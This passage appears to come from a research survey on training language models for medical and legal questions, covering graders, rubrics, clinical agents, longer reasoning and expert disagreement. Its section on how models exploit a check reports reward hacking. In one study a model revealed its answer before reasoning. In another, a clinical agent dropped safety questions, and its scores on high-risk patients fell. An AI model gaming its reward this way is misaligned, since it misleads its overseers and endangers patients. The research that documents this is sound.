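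### Graders that compare an answer with a reference

Multiple-choice options let a model guess, but without them a program has trouble recognizing a correct answer because it can be worded in different ways. For example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing. In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to compare each response with the correct answer instead of looking for identical wording.

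The researchers narrowed 192,000 exam questions to 40,000 by removing those that were too easy or short, or that might have several correct answers. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the remaining questions without answer options. They used half for supervised training on worked solutions that the grader had accepted, and the other half for reinforcement learning with the same grader. The smaller model's average score on medical tests rose from 55.4% to 59.8% after supervised training, and to 63.9% after reinforcement learning.

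This is good evidence that a language model with a reference answer can replace an exact check. But the researchers had selected questions with one clear answer, while doctors also have to treat patients whose condition has two reasonable treatments.

Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, applied the method to mathematics and to 48 college subjects, including medicine and law. They found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the questions from the college subjects had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could verify. The rest had answers with several parts or with explanations mixed in, so even school mathematics often needs a more flexible grader.

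The researchers asked two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o, whether responses matched the experts' answers. They measured agreement between the models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for the college subjects, so the models agreed about as well on college subjects as on mathematics when given a reference answer. The two models could still make the same mistakes, but the peer-reviewed version of the paper, by Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), also reports high agreement between language models and human evaluators.

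To make grading cheaper, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters to reproduce the larger Qwen model's verdicts. They then used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from each collection. These are the results, in percent, for one of their three training algorithms with pass-or-fail rewards:

| Questions | Before | Supervised training | Rule as grader | Model as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
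| School mathematics | 43.4 | 45.7 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Many college subjects | 15.0 | 23.1 | 26.3 | 28.1 |

With the model as grader, scores rose 19.6 percentage points in mathematics and 13.1 in the college subjects. In log-odds, both rose by 0.80, so by that measure mathematics had no advantage once both collections had the same kind of grader.

Among the college subjects, the humanities gained 18.1 points and science and technology gained 13.0. If formal reasoning were what made a field easy to train, science and technology should have gained more. But the humanities scores are consistent with a test of about 300 questions, so each score is uncertain by about five points in either direction.

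In a longer experiment, the gap in college scores between the two graders widened as the training set grew from 20,000 questions to 100,000. With the model grader, the college score rose from 30.8% to 35.0% and the mathematics score from 63.4% to 65.0%. Scores can differ by two or three points between runs, as the earlier 28.1% on 30,000 college questions shows, but this rise was steady. With the rule as grader, the college score fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, close to where the model had started.

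Both methods used the same questions and reference answers, so the decline must have come from how the rule graded responses. The rule passed any response that contained the reference answer, so a model could pass by listing several candidate answers. Su and colleagues do not establish whether that happened.

*RLPR* (2025) removes the separate grader by rewarding the model in training according to the probability it assigns to the reference answer. This also extends reinforcement learning to fields without reliable automatic checks, but someone still has to write the reference answer.

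### The thin evidence from law

Law was among the most common subjects in Su and colleagues' college questions, which came from Chinese exams. Their results suggest that training with a grader that has reference answers can help on a set of questions that includes law. They did not report a separate score for law, so we can't tell how much of the gain was in that subject.

Hu and colleagues' training on knowledge-intensive questions hardly changed the LegalBench score. Neither study trained a model to draft contracts or advise clients and then had lawyers assess the work.

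That leaves the hypothesis largely untested in law. Researchers could run an experiment like Liu and colleagues' with bar exam questions, which have answer keys. For legal advice, they would first have to find reference answers that lawyers accept, and a good argument for one client can be a poor one for another.

### Rubrics for open-ended answers

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical questions whose answers need several qualities at once. In one example, a 65-kilogram patient has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. A standard formula puts the total sodium bicarbonate requirement at 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm.

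A four-item version of their rubric could score two answers. Answer A recommends 150 mEq without explanation. Answer B recommends 400 mEq, far more than the reference, but explains its recommendation carefully.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Avoids giving the full 780 mEq without a warning | 0.9 | Met | Met |
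| Explains why treatment starts with a partial correction | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Notes that the test results indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | Not met | Met |

The score is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by 2.9, the total weight of all the criteria. Answer A scores (1.0 + 0.9)/2.9 and Answer B scores (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3)/2.9. Both equal 0.66, so training would reinforce the wrong dose as strongly as the right one.

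An ordinary answer key is a rubric with one criterion. Adding criteria makes it possible to reward several qualities, but it also lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. Gunjal and colleagues tried having the grading model read all the criteria and give a single rating from 1 to 10, which did better overall than the weighted sum. With a single rating, a good grading model could mark Answer B down heavily for its dose, but it would be harder to see how the model had weighed each criterion.

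In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's rubric-based medical test, and tested it on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses throughout.

| Training method | Score on held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall rating with no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
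| Rating with a rubric a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rating with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Rating with a rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points even without a rubric. Turning reference answers into rubrics added another 4.2 points. The paper claims that even its weakest rubric method was significantly better than using a reference answer alone, but the difference was only 0.3 points. These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from the expert knowledge in the reference answer, and less from putting it into a list.

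The exact weights seem to matter little. In a related experiment, a model trained with all the rubric information scored 37.2%, while one trained without the labels for each criterion's importance scored 38.8%. Leaving out the criteria for common errors did not change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the model-written rubrics may have missed the errors that mattered.

### Clinical work in several steps

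Doctors rarely receive a complete written case. They decide what to ask, when they have learned enough and what to do next. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) studied this process in three simulations: reviewing medication refills, diagnosing acute chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting the dose of a blood thinner.

A simulated patient has a hidden condition and a set of findings that the model can request one at a time. The model then chooses an action, such as emergency treatment. The reward is the value of that action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 for each finding requested. An action worth 0.90 after three requests therefore earns 0.81. Because the researchers wrote the simulations, they could calculate the best strategy exactly.

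Researchers trained MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters. In the diagnosis task, rewarding only the final result raised the average score from 0.251 to 0.285 across three training runs. But the model went from asking 2.5 questions per case to 1.8, while the best strategy asks about 3.9. In one high-risk case, the trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient, for a reward of 0.17. The best strategy was to gather four findings before starting emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83.

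In this simulation the check was exact, and careful questioning would have earned more reward. Training still produced a shortcut, because a single score at the end doesn't show which questions were useful. So a reliable final check may not be enough when a task requires a long series of decisions.

Murphy and Saenz tried giving credit during the process. They measured uncertainty about the patient's condition as entropy, and after each answer they added a multiple of the reduction in entropy to the training reward. They left this bonus out of the test score. In diagnosis, the average rose to 0.313, although the ranges of the two methods' results overlapped.

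The clearest improvement was in the 35 moderate-risk cases. At least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the best strategy's reward in 38% of these cases with outcome-only training and 67% with the other method. The model still asked only 2.1 questions per case. The test set contained just two high-risk cases, too few to show whether either method made the model safer in emergencies.

The bonus needed careful tuning. In the dosing task, a useful question reduced entropy by about 0.33, so multiplying that by 0.1 gave a bonus of 0.033, just above the penalty for asking the question.

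| Multiplier | Bonus for a useful question | Questions per case | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 0.010 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

The best strategy asks about 2.8 questions. Training with a multiplier of 0.1 brought the model closest to that number, but its average score fell below the −0.022 it had before training, so asking the right number of questions did not ensure good decisions. Each setting had only one training run, so the small differences in score could be due to chance.

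### How models exploit a check

Even with an answer key, a model can learn shortcuts that earn the reward. During Zhang and colleagues' training, the model began to open its reasoning with statements like "The correct answer is C" and justify the choice afterward. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so the model didn't have to reason first. When the researchers penalized this behavior, the model began revealing the answer early in other ways.

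In the refill task, Murphy and Saenz first used supervised training to teach the model to ask about safety issues such as kidney function, and it asked 2.8 questions per case. Outcome-only reinforcement learning then cut this to 1.3. The model improved by the reward it was trained on, and its average score rose from 0.318 to 0.431. But on the seven high-risk cases, where patients were most likely to come to harm, its score fell from 0.195 to 0.032, below the 0.151 it scored before any training.

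Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Su and colleagues and Chen and colleagues penalize a model for moving too far from its starting behavior. This limits how far training can exploit an error, but it can also limit what the model learns.
- *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a judge that lowers its ratings for excessive length. A second model also reduces the judge's own training reward when the judge prefers the right response for a faulty reason. The second model improved results by 0.5% to 3% on each benchmark.
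- *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a medical grader that looks up evidence and writes a critique before judging an answer. The paper reports substantially better results than earlier medical graders on four benchmarks.

Looking up evidence is the most relevant of these for medicine, because a grader can't detect a factual error if it lacks the correct information. Looking up evidence doesn't help when the evidence is unclear or experts disagree.

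### Whether the gains survive a different grader

A model trained and tested with the same fallible grader can score well by learning that grader's preferences. A gain is therefore more convincing when it also appears under a grader that wasn't used in training. Reusing a grader does no harm if its grades are correct, as with an accurate answer key.

The medical and scientific studies differ on this point:

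| Study | Grader in training | Grader in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Answer key | Answer keys, including those of other exams |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o with reference answers | Answer keys |
| Su and colleagues | Small model trained on Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts | Qwen2.5-72B |
| Gunjal and colleagues, medicine | GPT-4o-mini with rubrics | GPT-4o-mini with physicians' rubrics |
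| Gunjal and colleagues, science | GPT-4o-mini with rubrics | Answer key |

Chen and colleagues provide the most convincing evidence for model graders. Reinforcement learning with GPT-4o's verdicts raised scores by 4.1 points on tests that GPT-4o did not grade, so the model had learned more than how to satisfy GPT-4o. Su and colleagues' comparison is weaker evidence because the test judge also supplied the verdicts used to train the small grader. This overlap may explain some of the model grader's advantage over the rule.

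The independent evidence for rubrics comes from science, where the gain is smaller. Compared with training on a judge's overall rating alone, training with rubrics improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms, but the GPQA Diamond score by only 7%. The two figures come from different models and subjects, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much of the medical gain was specific to the judge.

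A gain on HealthBench under the training judge is therefore evidence that a model has learned to write answers that meet physicians' criteria as GPT-4o-mini applies them. To count it as medical expertise, one would also want physicians to prefer the trained model's answers in a blind comparison. In a related test, Murphy and Saenz plan to have a clinician review their simulated conversations without knowing how each model was trained.

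## Experiments with longer reasoning on medical and legal questions

Models may have improved slowly in medicine and law because they are missing many of the facts these fields depend on, rather than because developers lack ways to check answers. Researchers can test this by giving models more time to reason or documents to consult.

### A formula for four-option questions

Let k be the chance that a model has the facts a question requires, and r the chance that it combines them correctly when it has them. In all other cases the model guesses among four options and is right a quarter of the time. Its expected score is then

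score = kr + (1 − kr)/4

Two hypothetical models show how the same score can have different causes:

| | k | r | Score | Score with better reasoning | Score with every fact supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 67.8% | 70.0% (r = 1) | 96.3% |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.60 | 67.8% | 89.1% (r = 0.9) | 70.0% |

Model A's errors come mostly from missing knowledge. Even perfect reasoning adds only about two points, because the model lacks the facts for 40% of questions. Model B mostly makes reasoning errors, so it gains more than 21 points from better reasoning and very little from a textbook.

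Two test scores are needed to distinguish the two models. Rearranging the formula gives kr = (4 × score − 1)/3. Suppose a model scores 67.75% from memory and 96.25% with every relevant fact in front of it. The first score gives kr = 0.57. The second gives r = 0.95, because k is 1 when the model has all the facts. From memory, then, k is 0.57/0.95, or 0.6.

Because k and r multiply, raising either one increases the score more when the other is high. Raising r by 0.1 adds 4.5 points when k is 0.6 and 7.1 points when k is 0.95. Longer reasoning should therefore help more once the model has looked up the facts.

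The formula doesn't account for partial knowledge, which in practice can let a model rule out an option or two and guess correctly more than one time in four. It also ignores that reasoning can help a model recall a fact, in which case k and r don't vary independently.

### Sorting medical questions

In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 12,609 questions from 11 medical benchmarks into knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy groups. One knowledge-heavy question asks which element causes a particular livestock disease. A reasoning-heavy question describes a mechanic who became short of breath while repairing a plowing tractor, and who is wheezing and has contracted pupils. To choose a treatment, the solver must first work out that a pesticide has probably poisoned him.

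The researchers trained a small language model to do the sorting, using the labels that came with the benchmark MedXpertQA. It classed 32.8% of all the questions as reasoning-heavy, but the share varied enormously:

| Benchmark | Questions | Reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| MedBullets (four options) | 308 | 97.7% |
| MedBullets (five options) | 308 | 97.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 68.3% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 65.4% |
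| New England Journal of Medicine | 603 | 45.4% |
| The Lancet | 412 | 31.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and medicine) | 147 | 21.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 1,535 | 11.7% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 8.5% |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 4.2% |
| GPQA (medical questions) | 390 | 3.8% |

The overall figure depends heavily on MedMCQA, which supplies a third of the questions. Without it, the share would be 45%.

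The sorting is also only moderately reliable. On 100 MedXpertQA questions, half of each kind, the classifier matched the benchmark's labels 81% of the time, and a medical expert matched them 79% of the time. Since chance would give 50%, the expert's agreement amounts to a Cohen's kappa of 0.58. Language models comparing answers with a reference reached more than 0.86 in Su and colleagues' experiments. A formula based only on each question's word count matched the labels 72% of the time, so the classifier may partly be measuring length. If the classifier mislabels 19% of each kind of question on every benchmark, the true share of reasoning-heavy questions is closer to 22% than 33%.

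Some of the classifications look doubtful. The classifier put 96% of PubMedQA in the knowledge-heavy group, perhaps because its questions are short, but each question normally comes with the research abstract it is about, which supplies the key facts.

Even a perfect sorting would describe only what a question demands, but whether a question is knowledge-bound depends on the model. The livestock question is knowledge-bound for a model that has never encountered the answer, but a model that already knows the answer will get it right.

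### Which questions models miss

Every general-purpose model that Thapa and colleagues tested did worse on reasoning-heavy questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 77.0% on knowledge-heavy questions and 68.9% on reasoning-heavy ones, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.3% and 64.3%. This seems to contradict the idea that missing facts are what hold models back in medicine.

However, part of the gap in scores between reasoning-heavy and knowledge-heavy questions comes from differences in difficulty between the benchmarks. MedXpertQA, which is hard throughout, supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions but only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones. GPT-4o scored 91.1% on MedQA's knowledge-heavy questions but 27.7% on MedXpertQA's.

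Comparing two ways of answering the same questions avoids this problem. When prompted to reason step by step before choosing an option, Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.5 points higher on knowledge-heavy questions (48.4% to 56.9%) and 4.7 points higher on reasoning-heavy ones (36.0% to 40.7%). If the labels matched the formula's k and r, the larger gain should have been on the reasoning-heavy questions. Either the labels are poor or writing out the reasoning helps a model retrieve what it knows.

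Reinforcement learning with answer keys produced a similar result. After supervised training on medical reasoning, the same Llama model scored 60.5% on knowledge-heavy questions and 47.1% on reasoning-heavy ones. Reinforcement learning on 7,627 hard reasoning questions raised these scores to 63.6% and 49.0%. The same amount of training on hard knowledge questions raised them to 62.7% and 48.7%. The kind of training question made almost no difference, and both kinds improved knowledge scores at least as much as reasoning scores.

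### Measuring knowledge and reasoning in the same answer

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) separates the two within a model's written reasoning instead of sorting the questions. GPT-4o divides the reasoning into steps, and the researchers calculate two measures:

- The knowledge index is the share of steps whose medical content agrees with a passage retrieved from textbooks, as judged by GPT-4o. If four of five steps agree, the index is 80%.
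- Information gain measures how far each step moves toward the correct answer. A separate model calculates the answer's perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability. If perplexity falls from 8 to 5 after one step and to 4 after the next, the average gain is 2.

A reasoning step can score well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a true but irrelevant fact raises the knowledge index but doesn't help the model reach the answer.

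In four of five medical benchmarks, accuracy followed the knowledge index more closely than it followed information gain. On PubMedQA, accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with the knowledge index and 0.47 with information gain. For the average of all five benchmarks, the correlations were 0.998 with the knowledge index and about 0.7 with information gain.

These figures are not decisive. The published averages cover four trained models, all from the Qwen family and with 7 billion parameters. With four data points, a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from strongly negative to nearly 1. Information gain was about 9 on MedMCQA and below 2 on every other benchmark, so its average mostly reflects MedMCQA. The paper gives one model's average accuracy as 54.1% in the text and 60.0% in a table.

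Comparing the models' starting points is more informative. Two started from an ordinary Qwen model, and the other two from a version that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, largely on mathematics and code. After the same supervised medical training, the ordinary version averaged 52.8% and the distilled one 38.1%. Skill in mathematical reasoning didn't make up for weaker medical knowledge, though distillation may also have damaged the model in other ways, as it did in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

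Reinforcement learning alone raised the ordinary model's knowledge index from 49.7% to 60.2%, even though its reward supplied hardly any new facts. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to avoid lines of reasoning that contain false statements. In one example, a patient had lost hearing after chemotherapy. A model with only supervised training attributed the loss to the wrong drug and misdescribed how it works, while the model that also had reinforcement learning identified the right one. The knowledge index therefore measures the facts a model uses, which can be fewer than the facts it has stored.

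### Giving a model more time

Researchers had models reason through medical questions before reasoning models existed. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022), Liévin, Hother and colleagues prompted models to think step by step on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. An expert who read the output found that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, could often read the question, recall the relevant knowledge and reason with it. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models themselves. They found that step-by-step reasoning helped mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

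In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how much reasoning helps models answer medical questions. They trained Qwen models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions to difficult medical exam questions, using only solutions that reached the right answer. They then limited the number of tokens each model could write before answering. Accuracy rose with the limit up to about 4,000 tokens, then leveled off or fell.

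The researchers also inserted the word "Wait" when the models were about to stop reasoning, to make them continue. This had improved results in mathematics, but here it brought almost no gain and sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. One question asked which artery stops a fused kidney from rising to its normal position. The model correctly chose the inferior mesenteric artery after 253 tokens, but when it was made to continue, it stated something false and changed its answer.

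Huang and colleagues attribute the limit to missing knowledge. In one example, the small model trained on 1,000 questions produced the longest reasoning but still answered incorrectly, because it had not learned that a certain artery in the head branches from the internal carotid. The same model trained on 23,000 questions had learned this, as had the larger model, and both answered correctly after much shorter reasoning. With the same 1,000 training examples, the larger model averaged 68.2% across ten medical tests and the smaller one averaged 57.8%.

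These examples show that missing facts can keep a model from answering correctly, but the researchers didn't count how often this happens. A larger model also tends to reason better, so its higher score doesn't measure knowledge alone. The 4,000-token limit may not be a property of medicine either. Most of the medical training solutions were around 1,000 tokens long, and few exceeded 3,000, while the mathematics solutions in the study that inspired this one ran from about 2,500 to more than 15,000. The medical models may have stopped improving because they weren't trained to use more tokens.

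### When longer reasoning produces more errors

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested 14 models that companies had already trained to reason at length. They gave the models factual questions on many subjects and no access to outside sources. The models could decline to answer, so each response was correct, wrong or an abstention. The researchers call the share of wrong answers the hallucination ratio.

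Longer reasoning made little difference to most models' accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting and got almost the same number of questions right. GPT-5 improved by 3 to 5 points on FRAMES, a test whose questions require combining several facts, but only between the low and medium settings. Gemini 2.5 gained more than 6 points on a test of single facts when its limit rose from 256 tokens, which had cut off its reasoning, to 1,024, but it gained nothing from a further doubling.

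Wrong answers often became more common with longer reasoning. On the single-fact test, GPT-5-mini's ratio of wrong answers rose by more than 15 points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The ratio for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, rose by 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at the low reasoning setting. In one case, the model first guessed that an event took place "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became fairly confident in the date, which was wrong. A few models improved with longer reasoning, but mostly because they abstained more often.

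Exams that give no credit for abstaining hide this effect. A doctor would want to know whether a model is guessing, and longer reasoning can make a guess look better supported.

Thapa and colleagues tested how an early guess affects models by starting each response with a wrong answer and a remark that it might be mistaken. The score of MedReason, a medical model trained to imitate reasoning, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%, while o4-mini's hardly changed. The wrong guess reduced HuatuoGPT-o1's accuracy by 37% when the model had only supervised training, but by 15% after reinforcement learning with a grader. Training with a grader can therefore make a model better at abandoning a wrong first guess, which is useful in diagnosis regardless of what facts the model has learned.

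Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the limit. A model that reasons without outside sources is only processing information it already holds, so it can't end up with more information about the answer than it started with. Let I be the amount it holds about the correct answer, and m the number of equally likely answers. Then

chance of error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log m

If a model knows nothing relevant and there are 1,000 possible answers, it will be wrong at least 90% of the time, however long it reasons. The formula gives a weak bound for multiple-choice exams. With four options, it guarantees only an error rate of at least 50%, although a model that guesses is wrong 75% of the time.

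It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, like birthdays, so that knowing one doesn't help you infer another. But many medical facts are related. Someone who has forgotten a drug's side effects, for example, may be able to recover them by reasoning from how the drug works.

### Reasoning with a search tool

The clearest evidence that documents help comes from the same researchers' test of GPT-5-mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts. Without a search tool, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy stayed the same and its hallucination ratio rose by more than 10 points. With the tool, longer reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination ratio from 16.6% to 8.0%.

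The formula predicts this result when k starts low. Reasoning helps little until the model can obtain the facts, and then it helps a good deal. Some of the extra computation went into searching, so the gain doesn't come from reasoning alone. The questions aren't medical, and their answers are definite facts stated somewhere in the documents.

Medical evidence of this kind is scarcer. Thapa and colleagues tested retrieval that gave Llama 3.1 8B the two most similar solved questions from a training set. The best version reached 57.3% on knowledge-heavy questions and 43.5% on reasoning-heavy ones, compared with 56.9% and 40.7% for step-by-step prompting. But solved examples give a model both facts and a demonstration of how to reason, so this test doesn't isolate the value of the facts.

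GPT-5.4 did better on HealthBench Professional inside ChatGPT for Clinicians than on its own. If most of that gain came from consulting medical sources, missing facts were a large part of the model's difficulty. But the product may differ from the model alone in other ways, so testing this would require turning off the sources and leaving everything else unchanged.

### Choosing among attempts without a check

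A model can also use test-time compute to attempt one question several times. When o1 wrote contest programs, a grader chose among its attempts. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's own confidence could replace the grader.

Their simplest method uses entropy, which is high when a model spreads its predictions over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favors one. The method measures entropy near the end of each attempt and selects the attempt where it is lowest. These are the results for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, in percent:

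| Test | One attempt | Most common answer | Lowest entropy | Any of 32 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 50.0 | 65.8 | 54.2 | 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.3 | 44.1 | 47.7 | 79.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 19.0 | 18.2 | 21.5 | 35.0 |

The last column shows the score if a perfect check always picked a correct attempt when there was one. Choosing by entropy achieved only about a seventh of that possible gain on these three tests. The GPQA figure overstates what a check could add, because 32 attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include a lucky guess.

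When a medical model with 4 billion parameters answered 100 difficult HealthBench conversations, the method lowered the average score by 1.5% in relative terms. A confident answer can still leave out things that a doctor would want to see. A more elaborate method generated 16 answers in parallel, periodically dropping some with high entropy and copying some with low entropy. It raised the average score from about 0.378 to 0.411, or 8.7%, without any outside check.

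The paper also reports a gain of 26.5% on complex clinical responses, but that method guided the model with the same rubric used to score its answers, and nobody has such a rubric for a new patient.

So the difficulty of checking answers limits what AI can gain in medicine from repeated attempts, but doesn't rule out a gain. The evidence comes from small models, and a larger model from the same medical family graded the HealthBench answers, so physicians might judge the gain differently.

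### Longer reasoning and retrieval in law

None of these experiments tested legal questions separately. The closest evidence on longer reasoning is o1's improvement over GPT-4 on the LSAT. The LSAT requires no knowledge of law, so k is close to 1 and the formula predicts that better reasoning will help. But o1 was also trained differently from GPT-4, and most legal work, unlike the LSAT, requires knowing or finding the law.

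*Knowledge or Reasoning?* suggests dividing legal answers into the steps law students learn: identify the issue, state the rule, apply it to the case and draw a conclusion. Stating the rule depends mostly on knowledge, and applying it depends mostly on reasoning. Suppose a tenant wants to recover a deposit. A search can find the statute and its deadline for returning the money, but deciding whether the landlord's deductions were reasonable may depend on how courts have treated similar cases, which may conflict.

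Researchers could give a model the same legal questions under four conditions, with short or long reasoning and with or without the relevant statutes and cases. If the documents help and longer reasoning alone doesn't, the errors come mainly from missing knowledge. If longer reasoning helps only when the model has the documents, both knowledge and reasoning matter. If the model still does poorly with both, the cause may be poor judgment, missing details about the client or disputed reference answers. The researchers would have to select the documents themselves at first, because a model that searches for them might find a repealed statute, and the results would then not separate search errors from the benefit of having the right documents.

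### What retrieval would mean for the hypothesis

If giving models documents closes most of the gap with mathematics and longer reasoning doesn't, the verifiability hypothesis explains less of the slow progress. Developers could then improve models' performance in a field by giving them better access to its texts, without building a grader for its answers.

Answer checking could still matter indirectly, because developers can use questions with known answers to train models to decide what to search for and which sources to trust. A stricter test would give models complete documents in both a checkable field and a judgment-heavy one, then compare how fast new generations improve in each. If the checkable field still gained more, missing facts could not explain the difference.

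Results from training with answer keys already suggest that missing facts aren't the whole explanation. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's MedQA score from 58.7% to 76.2%. By the formula, kr rose from 0.45 to 0.68. A model can learn few new medical facts from an answer key of single letters, so k was probably already at least 0.68 before training, which means r was at most about 0.66. The model was failing on at least a third of the questions for which it had the facts, and training with a simple check against the key corrected much of that. Some of those failures may have been trouble recalling a fact or presenting the answer.

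The best current models can be missing even fewer of the facts that exams test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 97.4% on MedQA implies a kr of about 0.97 if the questions had four options, so k must be at least that high, unless the model had seen some of the questions in training. If these models still fall short in clinical work, the cause must be either missing facts that exams don't cover or something other than missing facts.

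## Studies of expert disagreement in diagnosis and law

Flaws in the tests may cause part of the remaining shortfall in medicine and law. When experts disagree about a case, a model that gives a sound answer can lose points for differing from the reference label. How many points it can lose depends on why the experts disagree.

### How far disagreement can lower a score

Suppose experts judge whether a biopsy shows cancer, each is right 90% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), so they agree 82% of the time. A model that is always right scores 90% against one expert's labels.

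Now suppose that no fact settles the question. For one patient, 60% of experts favor surgery, 30% a drug and 10% waiting. Two experts chosen at random agree 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. A model does best by always answering "surgery", which matches a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time.

In both examples, a model can score higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other, although people often treat that rate as the maximum. A randomly chosen expert sometimes gives a minority answer, while a model can give the most popular answer every time. On yes-or-no questions, if experts agree at rate A, the maximum score lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. With 82% agreement, the maximum ranges from 82%, when experts are unanimous on most cases and evenly split on the rest, to 90%, when every case is equally hard.

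Skill can't raise a score on those coin-toss cases. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more generally that an expert may score no better on low-certainty labels than someone who labels at random.

Disagreement between experts also makes a model's measured progress smaller than its real progress. If a model is right on a share t of the biopsies, its expected score against one expert is 0.9t + 0.1(1 − t), or 0.1 + 0.8t. When the model improves from 60% to 80%, its expected score rises from 58% to 74%, so the measured gain is a fifth smaller than the real one.

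All this assumes that experts judge independently. If they all learned the same mistake from the same textbook, they can agree perfectly and still be wrong:

| | Two experts agree | Highest possible score | Score of a model that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert errs independently on 10% of cases | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| Opinion splits 60/30/10 | 46% | 60% | No single right answer |
| All experts make the same errors on 10% of cases | 100% | 100% | 90% |

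In the last row, a model gets the top score by repeating the experts' mistake.

### Physicians grading AI answers

The largest set of medical measurements comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's rubric-based test. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 29,511 cases in which physicians judged whether a model's response met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases, almost all of which had exactly two graders.

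Much of the 77.5% agreement could arise by chance, because physicians marked about 77% of the criteria as met. Two people who marked criteria as met at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas call this disagreement a structural ceiling on performance. By the formula above, the ceiling for a program that predicts one physician's verdicts is between 77.5% and 87%. An automatic grader could therefore match individual physicians more often than physicians match each other.

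Disagreement over grading probably can't explain by itself why HealthBench scores have stayed near 60%, a plateau that OpenAI suggests might reflect a "noise ceiling". If the grader wrongly failed 22.5% of the criteria that an ideal answer met, the answer would still earn about 78% of the positive points, though undeserved deductions could lower that further. Physicians may also disagree about which criteria belong in the rubric, which these data don't measure.

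Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where a separate panel had found missing context or ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4% of cases where the panel found only genuine medical ambiguity and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty.

Borgohain and Mariathas consider the effect of missing information modest because it explains only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. But its effect on the disagreement rate is considerable. If completing the unclear cases lowered their disagreement rate to 13.2%, the overall rate in this part of the data would fall from about 19% to 13%. Complete cases are also less like those in a clinic, where finding the missing information is part of the doctor's job.

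### Disagreement over diagnoses

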